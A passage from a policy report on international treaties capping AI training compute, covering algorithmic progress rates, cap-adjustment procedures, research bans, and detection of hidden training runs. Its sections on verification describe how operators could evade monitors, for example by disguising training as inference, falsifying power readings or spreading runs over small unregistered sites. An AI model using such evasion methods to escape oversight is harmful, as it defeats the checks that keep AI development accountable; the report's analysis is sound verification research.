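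These are good reasons to choose a low number, but they don't favour 10²⁴ over 10²³ or 10²⁵. MIRI accepts this, calls the figures its best guess, and describes adopting them as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough for superintelligence with the methods known when the agreement begins. If the cap is too low, the world would forgo any benefits of larger models that would have been harmless. A reader of MIRI's explanation objected that governments would resist a cap so far below the thresholds in current laws. MIRI replied that it had concentrated on safety, and the reader suspected that lawmakers had chosen their thresholds for political convenience.

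States have agreed before to limits below what they already had. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and to the START treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. In both cases the negotiators could agree on a number and leave it unchanged for years, but they could not do that with a compute cap.

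### How fast methods improve

Researchers describe progress in methods with a quantity called effective compute, which is the actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some starting date. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a cap that begins at C₀ holds ability steady after t years only if it has fallen to

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

The standard value of r is 3, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that examined only pre-training in language models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar estimates, including a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

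Newer estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) sorts models released between 2023 and 2025 by their scores on a general index of ability. For each level of ability, it tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach that level so far and fits a line to the decline. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of all the lines falls about 60-fold. The paper's forecast for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

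In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter that reviews the whole literature, the writer's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Here is what each rate would do to a cap that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Cap after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of both ranges | 2.5 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²² | 9.8 × 10²⁰ |
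| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 10²² | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁴ |
| 20-fold | MIRI's forecast | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 9.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 60-fold | Top of MIRI's measured range | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁶ |

The last column can't be right for the faster rates. At tenfold a year, it implies that a capable general model could be trained in a tenth of a second on a single H100, which won't happen. The faster rates must fall at some point, but they could seriously weaken a treaty before then.

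The rate at which training methods become more efficient matters more than where the cap starts. If efficiency triples each year, better methods make up the thousandfold difference between the lowest and highest caps in a little over six years. If it grows tenfold each year, they do so in three. The rate also determines how soon a developer could legally reproduce today's best models. If the cap stayed at 10²⁴, a developer could match Grok 4 in less than six years at the threefold rate, or less than three at the tenfold rate.

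The other limits in a treaty would have to fall along with the cap. If MIRI's cap fell tenfold a year, it would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP after two years. After that, developers could exceed the cap with runs too small to require reporting. If the cap fell threefold a year, then after five years the 16 H100s that anyone may own without monitoring could reach it in three days. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips, which are harder to find.

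### How far to trust the estimates

The evidence for some rapid progress is good. Epoch AI cites gpt-oss-20b, a small 2025 model that scores much higher than GPT-3 on a widely used knowledge test, although both took about the same compute to train. The comparison implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

The exact rate is harder to establish. Few models have both a reliable compute estimate and a comparable test score, so a few data points can determine the result. In one extreme case, two similar models from different companies came out a month apart, and the newer one used about a fifth of the compute. Taken at face value, that is a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200 million-fold in a year. Some statistical models also assume that every company has equally good methods at any given time. The newsletter's writer made this assumption in an earlier paper, and reports a critic's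 argument that the true growth rate could be as low as a ninth of that paper's estimate. Developers may also train their models to do well on the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

Another problem is that the estimates include savings in small models that depended on large ones, because the usual compute count for a distilled model leaves out the larger model it learned from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and took 3% of the compute. Under a treaty, developers could still copy existing large models, but nobody would be training better ones to copy.

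Some improvements also save more compute at larger scales. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, it would need more than 20,000 times less. This is a very long extrapolation, because the largest runs in the experiment used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP. If much of the measured progress has come from using a few good ideas at ever larger scales, progress should slow once a treaty stops the scaling.

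Past rates therefore probably overstate how fast a cap would have to fall once it was in force. They are a better guide to the years before that, when companies would still be scaling up. If progress ran at between 1.7-fold and tenfold a year, a treaty that took two years to negotiate would need a starting cap three to 100 times lower than the one first proposed to have the same effect.

### Sudden advances, and AI that does AI research

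Progress in methods is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the invention of the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. After another advance of that size, a 10²⁴ cap would have to drop immediately to 1.4 × 10²³. If it were lowered late, a developer could already have trained a model with the new method, and the treaty could not recall copies of its weights. A cautious cap would therefore have to be far enough below the level that current methods require to allow for any discoveries made before the next revision.

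The margin would need to be much larger if AI systems took over AI research. Better systems could find better methods, which would produce still better systems without any increase in training compute. In models of this loop, progress speeds up if efficiency more than doubles each time total research effort doubles, and the loop fades out if efficiency less than doubles. Epoch AI reports that current estimates fall both above and below that threshold.

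The newsletter's writer considers a runaway loop less likely than before, mainly because researchers may need large training runs to get the full benefit of new methods. This favors a treaty, because a cap would prevent those runs. But the writer still gives about a 15% chance to an acceleration on the scale of a 100,000-fold gain in one year. A 10²⁴ cap would then have to fall to 10¹⁹ within that year, faster than any committee could lower it.

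Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up research towards superintelligence by much. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That growth in use doesn't show how much faster the researchers are making discoveries, but it makes it risky to assume that methods will improve at the pace of 2012 to 2023.

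### Who would lower the cap

Miotti would have a conference of all the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review and adjust the cap. The parties would also negotiate to create an international agency, which would later take over the adjustments. The agency could lift the cap if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The articles on the conference don't specify how the parties would vote, or whether a lower cap would bind a state that opposed it.

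Under general treaty law, a treaty amendment normally binds only the states that accept it. Every party could therefore have to ratify each reduction in the cap, and parliaments often take years to do so. In the meantime, different caps would apply in different countries.

Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, allows the parties to tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers by a decision at one of their meetings. They first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes most of the developing countries and most of the developed ones. The decision binds all parties, even those that voted against it, without ratification. Only an amendment, such as one that adds a new chemical, has to be ratified. The original protocol required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main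 ozone-destroying gases. The parties used this procedure in 1990 and 1992 to require an almost complete phase-out by 1996.

A compute treaty could adopt the same legal device, but it would need a faster timetable. Under the Montreal Protocol, parties receive a proposed adjustment six months before the meeting, and an adopted one normally takes effect six months after the official notice. If methods improve tenfold a year, they would cancel out a tenfold reduction in the cap before it took effect. Scholefield and colleagues note that Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds may need revising as often as every couple of months. The majority vote could also be a problem, because the United States and China would have far more at stake than other parties, and neither is likely to let the rest outvote it on its own AI industry.

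The MIRI draft gives up broad participation for speed. A technical body would propose changes to the cap, and an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would approve them by consensus. In an emergency, the technical body's Director-General could change the cap immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The technical body would base its proposals partly on tests of new models trained with compute between the monitoring threshold and the cap, which would show how much developers were getting out of a given amount of compute.

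The weakness of this procedure is that either country could veto an emergency reduction, and the old, higher cap would then return after a month, however strong the evidence for the lower one. A country that had just found a more efficient method would have the most to gain from a veto. Negotiators could remove that advantage by writing a schedule of reductions into the treaty and requiring both countries' consent to stop it, so that the cap would keep falling during a dispute. But the negotiators would have to agree on a rate in advance, and the available estimates range from twofold to 200-fold a year.

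National regulators can revise a threshold more easily than treaty members could, because they don't need a rival government's permission. Scholefield and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act, the former US executive order and a vetoed California bill all provided for an official body to revise their thresholds.

### Restricting research so that the cap can stay put

If better methods force the cap down, a treaty could try to stop people from developing them. Scher and colleagues reluctantly propose this. They argue that if methods kept improving steadily under a cap, ordinary home computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous. Governments might not be able to monitor those computers, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to try. They also worry about sudden advances and about entirely different approaches to AI that need little compute from the start.

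Restrictions would help even if they only slowed progress. If they cut the yearly gain to 1.5-fold, a 10²⁴ cap would have to fall only to about 1.3 × 10²³ after five years and 1.7 × 10²² after ten. With a tenfold yearly gain, the cap would have to fall to 1.7 × 10²² in less than two years.

The draft would restrict research on:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train
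- ways to train a model on scattered groups of chips, outside monitored facilities
- better AI chips and better ways to manufacture them.

An international office would classify this research as controlled or banned. States would have to monitor controlled research and open it to review, and nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. To back up the ban, the draft would also limit training runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would check the code before each run began.

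To verify the ban, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because they estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are critical to leading models. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more have basic technical knowledge.

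The most serious practical objection is that research needs much less equipment than training does. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with common hardware could develop an alternative approach to AI, and that verifying a ban would take constant effort. They still expect legal restrictions to hamper such groups badly, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, and large secret projects would attract intelligence agencies' attention. That answer is reasonable for companies and universities, but weaker for a government that runs a small secret programme with its own scientists.

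It may also be hard to say what counts as restricted research. Epoch AI's newsletter attributes much of the recent progress in AI to better training data. The MIRI draft covers methods for selecting and generating data, but people clean and select data for many ordinary purposes, and a technique developed for a medical model may work just as well for a general one. The office would have to decide in many such cases whether the work was restricted and therefore a crime.

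A government with the power to question researchers, track their careers and forbid publication could also threaten freedom by using that power for other ends. The MIRI team reply that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. They suggest that narrow legal powers, openness and control shared among several countries would limit abuse. Their reply will persuade only people who already think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon if nobody stops it.

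Historical precedents offer mixed support for such restrictions. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. The law's constitutionality remains unsettled because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine before the Supreme Court could rule. The United States also used export rules to hold back the spread of cryptography until 1996. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with DNA. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents of this kind show that governments can adopt such restrictions, but do not guarantee that the restrictions would work for AI.

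One reader of MIRI's explanation of its thresholds went further, suggesting that 10²⁰ FLOP, about 28 hours on a single H100, might be enough to build a superintelligence with the right method. No government could enforce a cap at that level, so the reader wanted a plan that never depended on enforcing one. A research ban is meant to stop people from finding such a method, but nobody yet knows how long it would delay them. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves the effect of research bans on the falling threshold to future work.

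## Could a hidden training run be detected?

As the cap falls, inspectors would need to find smaller groups of chips to enforce it. *How to Catch a GPU* divides the work of catching violators into three tasks: tracking every new AI chip, finding the chips that already exist, and checking that declared chips do nothing forbidden. Most of the detail in the eight proposals it compares concerns declared chips. The paper concludes that inspectors would fail first at finding AI chips outside declared facilities.

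### How many chips it takes to break the cap

At about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, 10,000 H100s together do 4 × 10¹⁸. To reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, they need

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 250,000 seconds

or about three days. The same division gives the other times below.

| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
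| 1,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 100 | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 16 | 5 years | 6 months | 18 days |

The bottom row covers the 16 H100s, or other chips of equal power, that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep unregistered. Few developers would wait five years for a model. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a study for MIRI, estimates the longest run worth starting. During a long run, chips get cheaper, methods improve and budgets grow, so a rival who starts later can still finish first. If these three things grow at yearly rates of g_H, g_S and g_I, the limit in years is

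T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

At recent growth rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow these rates to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which raises T to about two years. By this measure, 16 chips are too few to break a 10²⁴ cap, because they would need five years. But an H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which would cut that to two and a half years, not much longer than T.

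The 16-chip limit stops working when the cap falls. The treaty might need a cap of 10²³ FLOP within a year or two, and 16 unregistered chips could exceed that in six months. To restore the five-year margin, the parties would have to cut the limit to one or two chips. Inspectors would then have to keep track of almost everyone who owned an AI chip.

### Tracking new chips

New chips are the easiest to control because so few companies can make them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon using extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC uses these machines to manufacture almost all of the world's advanced processors. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to avoid delays, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it. TSMC also dominates the final step, joining the processor and memory in one package, which no other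 company can do at a comparable scale.

Inspectors could count chips at a small number of sites and follow each one from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. They could also compare the number of processors with the amount of memory sold, so a company hiding chips would have to falsify several firms' records. The parties would refuse transfers to anyone outside the system and halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* describes these measures as technically sufficient today, because in the worst case the parties could stop making new chips altogether.

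A registry of this kind needs engineering work but no new science, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The chips could also help confirm their own location. A trusted server would send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than about 300 kilometres away. Several dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

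Smuggling is a more immediate problem. Traders already get around US export controls by sending chips through third countries. Huawei also sells AI chips, so inspectors would need access to its suppliers as well as TSMC. Nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips now, because it would be too large and complex. A lower cap would make older, simpler chips useful to a violator, and secret factories for those would be more feasible, though they would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres that used their chips.

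### Checking declared data centres

Inspectors would first visit each data centre, count its chips and install cameras so that nobody could remove any unnoticed. The operator would then give them a log of what the chips had been doing. The inspectors would have to show that the log left too little unexplained chip time for a forbidden run, a method Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting".

A low cap makes a hidden training run hard to detect. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, and a data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million H100-hours in a month. Inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of those hours to rule out a run that month, and for more than 99% to rule one out over a year. If the operator could split the run among several data centres, they would have to account for an even larger share. With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same data centre couldn't complete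 a forbidden run in a year even if it did nothing else.

**Telling training from inference.** Unlike inference, training updates the model's parameters, and these updates leave a trace in the power a chip draws. In a large cluster, the chips also pause about once a second to exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference lacks this rhythm because the mix of customers' requests keeps changing.

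AI chips report their own power use and temperature, but the operator controls the software that handles those readings and could falsify them. Researchers have therefore tested sensors outside the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program used five seconds of current readings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. The program still detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a rule raised that last figure to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

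Inspectors could instead record the permitted work and raise an alarm at anything different, so they would not have to guess in advance how an operator might cheat. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor of this kind, which flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second intervals that contained hidden training. In a day-long test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work. But if the operator trains a model while inspectors are making the original recordings, the monitor can miss later training without any sign that it has failed. The tests also used a single GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a leading one.

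A treaty would be cheaper to run if one power meter could monitor a whole data centre. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre's power draw and looked for the rhythm of training in it. A meter that took two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The most effective disguise went undetected in 13% of runs over a day, but required about two to four times as much compute for the same result. The figures are promising but come from a mathematical model, and nobody has yet repeated the test in a real data centre. Other computing work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

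A power meter is much worse at measuring how much computation took place, because the energy per operation varies widely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements of an Nvidia A100 in which one operation took anywhere from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending on the number format and the data. An operator could declare operations that use a lot of energy, run ones that use less, and use the difference for hidden work. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the chip could openly have done in that time.

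Stricter checks, including re-running the declared work, cut the figure to 0.059, a large improvement but still too high to enforce a low cap. If the same fraction applied to 10,000 H100s, inspectors could not rule out one hidden 10²⁴ FLOP run about every three weeks. The fraction is the most an operator might hide, and real operators would probably manage less.

Inspectors could attach devices to the cables between servers and record random samples of the traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes tapping individual chips as very difficult, because the data moves at terabytes per second. Traffic between servers moves at about 100 gigabytes per second, which is more manageable, but it reveals less.

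A simpler method is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry the text of answers to customers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in ordinary training. This method needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code. It becomes less effective as developers learn to train with less communication between chips.

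**Re-running samples.** During a training run, the operator would regularly save a copy of the model's parameters and give inspectors a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that commits the operator to that copy without revealing it. Inspectors would later choose segments of the run at random, repeat the computation and compare the results. If 5% of the logged segments were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). If 1% were false, inspectors would need about 300 checks for the same chance.

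**Controls on the chip.** H100s already contain counters that record operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and operators can access them through the chip's built-in software. Engineers have proposed two stronger designs. One would spread thousands of security circuits across the chip, each of which would shut down part of it unless a regulator kept renewing a licence. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. The other would put a "guarantee processor" between the chip and the outside world, in a sealed case that would erase stored secrets or disable the chip if anyone broke in.

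*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop controls of this kind and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one version of the guarantee processor, which they think engineers could design and test in less than two years and then add to existing chips.

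| Method | State in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Usable now | Needs many inspectors with regular access |
| Building power meters | Usable now for finding large loads; training detection tested in simulation | Poor measure of how much computation took place |
| Current probes | Tested on single GPUs | Unproven on clusters |
| Slow external links | Possible with small changes to existing equipment | Training methods that need little communication |
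| Location checks | Need engineering but no new science | Theft of a chip's secret key |
| Re-running samples | Research | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| On-chip meters and off-switches | Research | Years from wide use |

### Protecting secrets during inspections

A company will not want inspectors from a rival country to see its training methods or its model's weights, and a government will not want them to see military work. Even a probe installed on a power cable for verification could also be used for spying, because researchers have used the kind of physical signal it measures to work out the structure of a neural network.

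Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running samples in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak anything, though they call that "a tall order". Another option is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and releases only the agreed result, such as whether a run stayed under the cap. H100s have one, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that it does not yet work across groups of chips, so it can't yet be used for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart also raise the possibility that an AI inspector trusted by both sides could read secret code and report only whether the operator had complied.

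Physical access can replace much of the missing technology, but it makes the secrecy problem worse, because inspectors who stand beside the machines and question the staff learn more than a sealed meter would record. If the parties could not agree on how much to show, they could still switch the chips off and check that they stayed off. *How to Catch a GPU* relies on this as the last resort, and therefore considers declared chips a solvable problem. Switching the chips off would also stop all the permitted work they were doing.

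### Finding chips that nobody has declared

If inspectors could follow every new chip, they would only have to search for those sold before the treaty began, but there are many of these. Epoch AI counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's survey of large data centres covered only 15% of the chips.

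*How to Catch a GPU* suggests that further research would trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. If a million chips were as fast as H100s and worked together, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 40 minutes. That million is a rough upper limit on what someone could be hiding, since many of the unknown owners are probably small firms with nothing to conceal.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs big cooling towers or chillers. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have such equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

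One computer program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which were between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are weak evidence about exactly where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do better than a single public study. However, none of the operators in the sample was trying to hide a data centre. One who was could generate electricity on site, build underground or disguise the cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that, with active concealment, inspectors could not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it considers 100,000 difficult to conceal.

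Satellites would be more useful for enforcing high caps than low ones. A site just below 10 MW could complete about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two years, so satellites could help to enforce the 10²⁷ cap in *A Narrow Path*, at least against single sites that made no effort to hide. The MIRI cap is about 250 times lower than what a site just below 10 MW could complete, and each reduction in the cap would widen the gap. A lower cap is safer if everyone obeys it, but inspectors would have to rely much more on chip records and informants than on satellites.

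Electricity records could reveal smaller sites in a country that cooperates. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 16 H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. They also run day and night, while most businesses use far less power after closing time, so a group of 16 chips with its own electricity meter would stand out. British Columbia provides a good precedent. Parshall estimates that cannabis growers there were stealing power at some 4,000 sites of about this size. The electricity company cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the power entering each part of the grid with the power recorded on customers' meters.

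An evader could instead put the chips inside a larger business, where their use would blend in. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide 16 chips. Inspectors would then have to pick sites at random. If K of N possible sites contain hidden chips and inspectors visit n of them, the chance of missing them all is roughly

(1 − n/N)ᴷ

A 10²⁶ FLOP training run would need about 130 such sites. With fewer than 3,000 visits a year, inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one within two years. A 10²⁵ FLOP run would need only 13 sites, so the same chance of detection would require about 24,000 visits a year, close to the 30,000 that US workplace safety inspectors make.

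Parshall does not work out the figures for a 10²⁴ run. At the same chip speed, such a run would need only two sites, and the formula then gives about 90,000 visits a year. So random inspection works well against a large secret run but badly against the small runs that a low cap prohibits. Parshall also assumes that the grid data have not been falsified and that nobody generates power off the grid. Those assumptions are reasonable when a government is looking for private violators on its own territory, but not when the government is the violator.

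### Spreading a run over many small sites

Small sites matter because training does not have to take place in one building. In ordinary training, all the chips compare results at every step, which requires extremely fast connections. In a newer family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging a compressed summary of the changes. Rahman simulated such runs over ordinary internet connections, keeping every site within the 16-chip limit and every run within two years.

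| Training compute (FLOP) | Sites | Cost of hardware | Compute for an equally good model at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

By these estimates, a small company could afford to break the MIRI cap. Larger runs become very inefficient, partly because the copies of the model diverge and partly because a model that fits in the memory of a small site is too small to benefit fully from so much training. An evader who spent $3.8 billion would get a model that could have been trained in a normal data centre with a fifth of the compute.

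The largest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of MIRI's cap. Estimates for larger runs are extrapolations, since the experiments behind the simulation used at most 16 copies of a model. The results are also sensitive to assumptions. Using a modified version of the same simulator and assuming faster internet connections, Parshall estimates that a 10²⁶ FLOP run would need only 130 to 300 sites, compared with Rahman's estimate of 4,706. If Parshall is right, large hidden runs would be much cheaper than Rahman's figures suggest.

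An evader might not need to own any chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how a developer could divide a run among several cloud companies so that it looked like a small customer to each one. The companies might notice the pattern of communication, but only if they shared information about their customers.

Rahman recommends a chip registry, because spreading a run over many sites takes more chips in total. Another recommendation is to require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its computing power is under the limit. This would force evaders to use smaller models or more sites, and would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ run by about half. It would do less to stop a 10²⁴ run, which could fit within the memory limit at two sites. Rahman rejects slowing down internet connections, because it would hurt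 everyone else, and monitoring internet traffic, because distributed training can use less bandwidth than an ordinary household connection provides, so monitoring would reveal little.

### What insiders and intelligence agencies could add

A secret training run needs people to buy, install and repair the hardware, and any of them could report it. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site would need a technician about once a year. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information, and in 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal exports of AI chips. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but not against states. An employee of a secret government laboratory has more to fear from reporting than a private employee does, and may believe the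 work is patriotic.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It compares hiding an unapproved run from inspectors who work beside AI companies' staff and question them to taking off from an airport without the control tower noticing. That is plausible for existing companies with thousands of employees, but less so for a programme that a government sets up separately and never declares.

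Intelligence agencies could also look for such a programme by following large purchases of chips and cooling equipment, intercepting communications, recruiting informants, and noticing when well-known researchers stopped publishing or changed jobs. If four independent methods each had a 50% chance of finding a hidden site, together they would have a 94% chance. But a government can weaken several of these methods at once by falsifying electricity records, restricting inspectors' movements and threatening potential informants. Nobody outside the agencies knows how likely they would be to succeed.

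The chance of detection does not have to reach 100% to deter cheating. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, in which a rational violator holds back if

P(caught) > gain / (gain + penalty)

If a government thinks the benefit of a secret model equals the harm from the penalty, a 50% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. If it thinks the benefit is 19 times the harm, the chance has to exceed 95%. Deterring a state that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage would require the highest chance of detection, and that state would also be the most able to lower it.

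## What powers would the compliance commission need?

Detecting violations deters cheating only if someone can act on them. The open letter gives the commission one task, monitoring whether the parties comply. PRNewswire's release compares the commission's role to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The fuller drafts give the commission more powers, because monitoring alone would not let it enter a suspect building or make anyone stop.

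### The bodies in the drafts

TAISC would set up an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission. The draft reserves the largest permitted training runs for the joint laboratory, and the same runs would be illegal elsewhere, so someone would have to police the laboratory as well as everyone else.

Miotti's treaty leaves the agency to be negotiated later. Until then, each state would enforce the cap at home, declare its large concentrations of chips, and report suspected violators to the UN Security Council. The agency would both research very powerful AI and decide when to lift the cap. This is a conflict of interest, because it would be deciding whether its own project should go ahead.

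MIRI has published two much more detailed designs. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September 2025 on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) with a governing council of 15 states. In November, Scher and colleagues published a revised version, the MIRI draft discussed in earlier sections, in which the United States and China run the council alone, at least at first.

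| | Miotti's agency (2023) | ISIA (September 2025) | US–China council (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | To be negotiated | All parties meet yearly; council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | United States and China, with room for others later |
| Voting | To be negotiated | One vote each, simple majority for most decisions, no vetoes | Consensus; either country can veto the technical body |
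| Budget | To be negotiated | Dues from all parties, based on the UN's scale | Dues from council members only |
| Inspections | Protocol for independent evaluators, to be negotiated | Continuous checks at declared clusters; up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory | US and Chinese inspectors at training sites; council approves challenge inspections |
| Power over the cap | Could adjust or lift it | Director-General can change it for 30 days; a council majority can make the change last | Same emergency power, but either country can stop the change from lasting |

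Scher and colleagues give two reasons for the smaller council. The United States and China would have outsized influence over the rules whatever the treaty's terms, and a council with fewer members can change the rules faster.

Taiwan complicates both designs because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, but it lets the IAEA inspect those facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States.

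Scholefield and colleagues would give the job to a network of national AI safety institutes with authority to pause development. That might work well for policing companies, but governments would have less reason to trust a rival country's institute to report on that country's own military laboratories.

### From first signal to response

Suppose a state that has joined the treaty hides 2,000 H100s in a disused factory and starts a run that will break the 10²⁴ cap. The chips need about two weeks. Under the September treaty, the case could go like this:

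1. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every party gives ISIA a register of its clusters above 16 H100s, with locations and serial numbers. It updates the register every 90 days. The factory is missing from it.
2. An electrician reports the factory to ISIA. The treaty voids any contract that forbids such a report, and parties must offer asylum or other protection to informants and their families.
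3. A rival state asks for an explanation. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer.
4. The answer doesn't satisfy the rival, which asks for a challenge inspection. If a majority of the council agrees, the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
5. The inspectors report what they found, leaving out anything irrelevant to the treaty, and the council votes on whether the state has broken the rules.
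6. If it has, the council can require closer monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military force.

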